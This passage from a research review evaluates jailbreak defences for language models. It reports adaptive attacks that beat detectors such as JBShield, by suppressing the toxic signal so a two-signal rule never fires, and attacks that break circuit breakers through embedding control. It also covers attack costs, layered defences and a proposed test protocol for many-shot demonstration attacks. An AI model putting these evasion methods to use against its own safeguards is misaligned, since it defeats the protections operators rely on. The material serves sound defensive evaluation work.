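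*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) attacks a defence that combines detection with steering. JBShield measures a "toxic" signal and a "jailbreak" signal in the activations at the prompt's last token, each at a single layer, and flags the prompt if both exceed their thresholds. A second component adds the toxic direction to the activations when it detects the toxic signal, and subtracts the jailbreak direction when it detects the jailbreak signal. JBShield's developers had reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B, even for attacks aimed at the two signals.

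Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield with full knowledge of the defence and up to 600 optimisation steps per request. They produced candidate prompts for 88 of 100 HarmBench requests, and 47 of the 88 (53.4%) drew a harmful answer without setting off the detector. With the steering component in place, that number fell to 27 (30.7%). When they recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples and attacked it again, the success rate against the detector ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

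In the strongest of the main settings, the attack prompts never triggered the toxic signal and always triggered the jailbreak signal. The detector needs both signals to flag a prompt, so hiding the toxic one was enough. By JBShield's design, hiding that signal also switches off the half of the steering that depends on it. Any correction that depends on measuring the model's state has this weakness, because an attack that avoids the measurement also avoids the correction. Derya and Sunar optimised their prompts against the detector, not the steering, so a direct attack on the steering might do better than 30.7%.

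Derya and Sunar then built a replacement detector that compares activations with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. It flags prompts whose 15 readings resemble neither those of plain harmless requests nor those of plain harmful ones. Its AUROC was 0.99 against the attack that had beaten JBShield, but that attack was not aimed at the new detector, so it counts here as a standard attack. Two further attacks, made with full knowledge of the new detector, succeeded on 4 and 7 of 100 requests.

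These results are good but leave gaps. Both attacks tried to make prompts resemble harmless requests, but the detector also passes prompts that resemble plain harmful ones, and neither attack tried to exploit that. The researchers tested only Llama-3-8B. Even without adaptation, the new detector caught only 58% of PAIR's fluent jailbreaks and 72% of AutoDAN's, while JBShield caught 77% and 97%.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got similar results when they attacked four other detectors that use a model's internal signals. They set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then optimised attacks with full knowledge of the detector. The table shows how often an attack both jailbroke the model and escaped detection. The last row shows their own detector, MTK, which tracks how close a prompt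 lies to a bank of harmless examples at every layer.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 17% | 13% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated these rates by multiplying the share of attacks that jailbroke the model by the share that escaped detection, which assumes the two are independent. For MTK on Llama-2, that is 72% times 24%, or about 17%. If every prompt that escaped detection also jailbroke the model, the true rate would be 24%. The attack on MTK had to optimise an approximation because the detector uses rankings, which have no gradient. A poor approximation would make MTK look stronger than it is.

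The learned steering field, in which a small network chooses the correction for each activation, also held up fairly well. Chen, Wang and colleagues attacked it on Mistral-7B and again measured StrongReject harm scores, which are not success rates. GCG scored 63.34% against the undefended model and 7.10% against the field when the attacker ignored the defence. The score rose to 12.55% when the attacker optimised against the defended model, and to 15.54% when the attacker also used the field's gradients. Full knowledge of the defence roughly doubled the score but left it 75% below the undefended one.

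The same experiment suggests that a better search would make the attacks more effective. GCG searches for prompts that minimise a loss, which ended at 0.96 for the first adaptive attack and 0.82 for the second. The second attack's loss was the first's plus a term that cannot be negative, so if both searches had found the best prompts, the second loss would have been at least as high as the first. The first search must therefore have missed prompts with a lower loss.

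Attackers with more access were not always more successful in these studies. An attacker who saw only answers and scores broke circuit breakers, while attackers with full knowledge had a 7% success rate against Derya and Sunar's replacement. The adaptive attacks on that replacement, on MTK and on the steering field all built on GCG, a gradient-based method. Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable against language models and generally recommend searching over text directly. The low success rates may therefore be partly due to the attack method, and the method that broke circuit breakers would be a harder test.

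### Control of the input embeddings

An attacker who runs the model can directly set the embeddings, the vectors that enter its first layer, which nobody typing text can do.

In July 2024, a month after the circuit breakers paper appeared, Schwinn and Geisler's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* reported a 100% attack success rate with this kind of access on both released models. The original evaluation had found 15.7% on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. A better search raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. The rest of the increase came from generating 20 answers per request during the attack and counting the request as broken if any answer was harmful.

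The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler call this access unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models, and suggest using the attack as a sanity check and for testing models whose weights are public. Their result showed early on that the original attack had been too weak, but it doesn't establish what a text-only attacker can achieve.

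### Cost, layers and retraining

Defenders can reply that a defence is worth having if it makes each successful attack take much more computation. Derya and Sunar report that the better attack on their replacement needed 13 times as many optimisation steps as the attack on JBShield. This probably understates the difference. The JBShield average of 39.6 steps seems to leave out the 12 requests that produced no candidate, because those alone, at 600 steps each, would bring the average over 100 requests to at least 72. With them included, the attacker used about 230 steps per success against JBShield's detector and 7,350 against the replacement, or 32 times as many. But the successful attacks on the replacement took only 181 steps on average, so an attacker who gave up early on requests that were not working would need far fewer steps per success.

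Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, and argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day. That standard suits attempts to get instructions for a weapon, where one success is enough and the attacker can share the result. It may be too strict for misuse that needs many successes, or for a hosted model whose operator can ban accounts. In the prompt injection tests by Shah and colleagues, training one attacker took about 19,200 attempts. A company might notice that many attempts on its own service, but not on a private copy of an open model.

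Layering defences helps less when attackers adapt. Two defences that each let through 10% of prompts would together let through 1% if they failed independently, but an adaptive attacker looks for prompts that beat both, so the failures are not independent. Nasr and colleagues got past several detectors, even in combination, though they still recommend detectors for blocking unsophisticated attacks. A second layer can still be useful after an attacker has beaten the first, as JBShield's steering component cut the number of successful attacks from 47 to 27.

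The way the layers combine also matters. JBShield's detector flagged a prompt only when two signals were both present, so an attacker could evade it by suppressing either one. A rule that flagged either signal would have caught every one of those attack prompts, but it would probably raise more false alarms, and the attacker could then adapt to the new rule.

Defenders can also retrain a correction whenever a new attack appears. Nasr and colleagues compare this with research on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed to generalise. Searching for new attacks during training did make classifiers robust, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search. The steering field uses a similar search on simulated activations, which may help explain why its score stayed at 15.54%. ACT fits this account less well, because it learned from a fixed set of pairs and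 still resisted an adaptive attacker on three models.

Retraining is also limited in practice because a company can't recall weights it has released. It can update a model it hosts, but the attacker can start again after each update. To judge whether retraining is an adequate reply to adaptive attacks, researchers would need to run several rounds of attack and retraining on the same defence and record whether each round takes the attacker more effort than the last.

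### From single prompts to demonstrations

A limited search of work since June 2025 found no test in which attackers choose demonstrations to defeat a known steering or rerouting defence. Evidence on optimised prompts still gives some reason to think such attacks could work. A many-shot attacker can vary the topic, order, format and number of demonstrations by trial and error, without access to the model's internals.

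The additive formula shows what a better choice of demonstrations could be worth. Its γ, the weight of the evidence, describes an average over random sets of demonstrations. In the earlier made-up example with a fixed push at *m* = −3, the crossover point is

$$N^* = \left(\frac{12}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

With γ at 1, the attacker needs 144 demonstrations for an even chance of success. If careful selection doubled γ, 36 would be enough, the same number as random demonstrations need without steering. Careful selection could therefore cancel the whole benefit of the defence without lengthening the prompt.

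An attacker facing a leaky cap can also look for demonstrations whose influence bypasses the capped direction. In the earlier example, one-fifth of the evidence bypassed the cap, and the crossover point was 400 demonstrations. Doubling that share to two-fifths lowers the crossover point to 100. A fixed push holds until 144, so a cap that looks better when the demonstrations are random could do worse once the attacker adapts.

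These results also may not carry over to attacks made of demonstrations. Optimised strings may exploit odd inputs that don't occur in readable exchanges, although the attack that broke circuit breakers was not limited to such strings. Searching also takes many tokens when prompts are long. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used were nearly 70,000 tokens, so 160 attempts at that length would take about 11 million tokens for one request. But demonstrations don't have to match the final request, so an attacker might find a good set once and reuse it.

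ACT could be adapted to many-shot attacks fairly easily. The defender would pair a bare harmful request with the same request after *N* demonstrations, and train the model to produce matching activations on both. Since the request is identical in both prompts, the training could cover all of its tokens as well as the first few tokens of the answer. But the model might learn to ignore demonstrations in general. ACT's current training on harmless prompts preserves the model's behaviour only on single instructions, so the defender would need to add long harmless prompts whose examples the model should still follow.

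### A fair test

A fair test would vary the number of demonstrations and the attacker's knowledge together. Testing an uninformed attacker at 256 demonstrations and an informed one on single prompts would leave out the most important case, an informed attacker with many demonstrations. Researchers could test three attackers with different levels of knowledge at 0, 8, 32, 128 and 256 demonstrations, all drawn from the same large pool.

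| Attacker | Knowledge and access | Choice of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Doesn't know about the defence | Random |
| Output-only | Knows the type of defence and sees the answers | Search guided by the answers |
| Fully informed | Also knows the weights, directions and thresholds | Search guided by answers and internals |

Each attacker would get the same number of attempts per request at every length, since otherwise an attacker with more attempts could appear to have better knowledge. The attackers would choose their demonstrations using one set of requests and be tested on new requests. Researchers would report both the success rate per attempt and the success rate across all allowed attempts, because a defence can greatly lower the first but barely lower the second.

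Plotting the log odds of harmful compliance against the number of demonstrations would give one curve for an attacker who knows the defence and one for an attacker who doesn't. If the gap between the curves is constant, knowing the defence gives the same advantage at any number of demonstrations. If the gap widens, each added demonstration helps the informed attacker more, and a defence that looks adequate at 32 demonstrations could fail at 256.

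The comparison should include an undefended model, a fixed steering vector, an activation cap, a rerouted model and a refusal placed after the request. For each defence, the researchers would choose the strongest setting that keeps performance on harmless requests above an agreed level, because otherwise the harshest defence would rank first by making the model useless.

Performance on harmless tasks has to be measured with long prompts as well as short ones. At each length, the defended model should still learn a new task from harmless demonstrations, answer questions about a document, and summarise a batch of abusive messages for a moderator. The researchers would also need to count refusals of borderline but harmless requests at the end of long prompts.

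The number of requests limits how strong a claim the results can support. If an attacker fails on all of 100 randomly chosen requests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. People should also read a sample of the answers.

Two checks would show whether the attacks are strong enough. First, the attackers should succeed on nearly every request against the undefended model at the longer lengths, as the trained attackers did in the ACT study. Second, the fully informed attacker should never do clearly worse than the output-only one, because it could always ignore the extra information. If it does, the researchers need to improve the search before they credit the defence.
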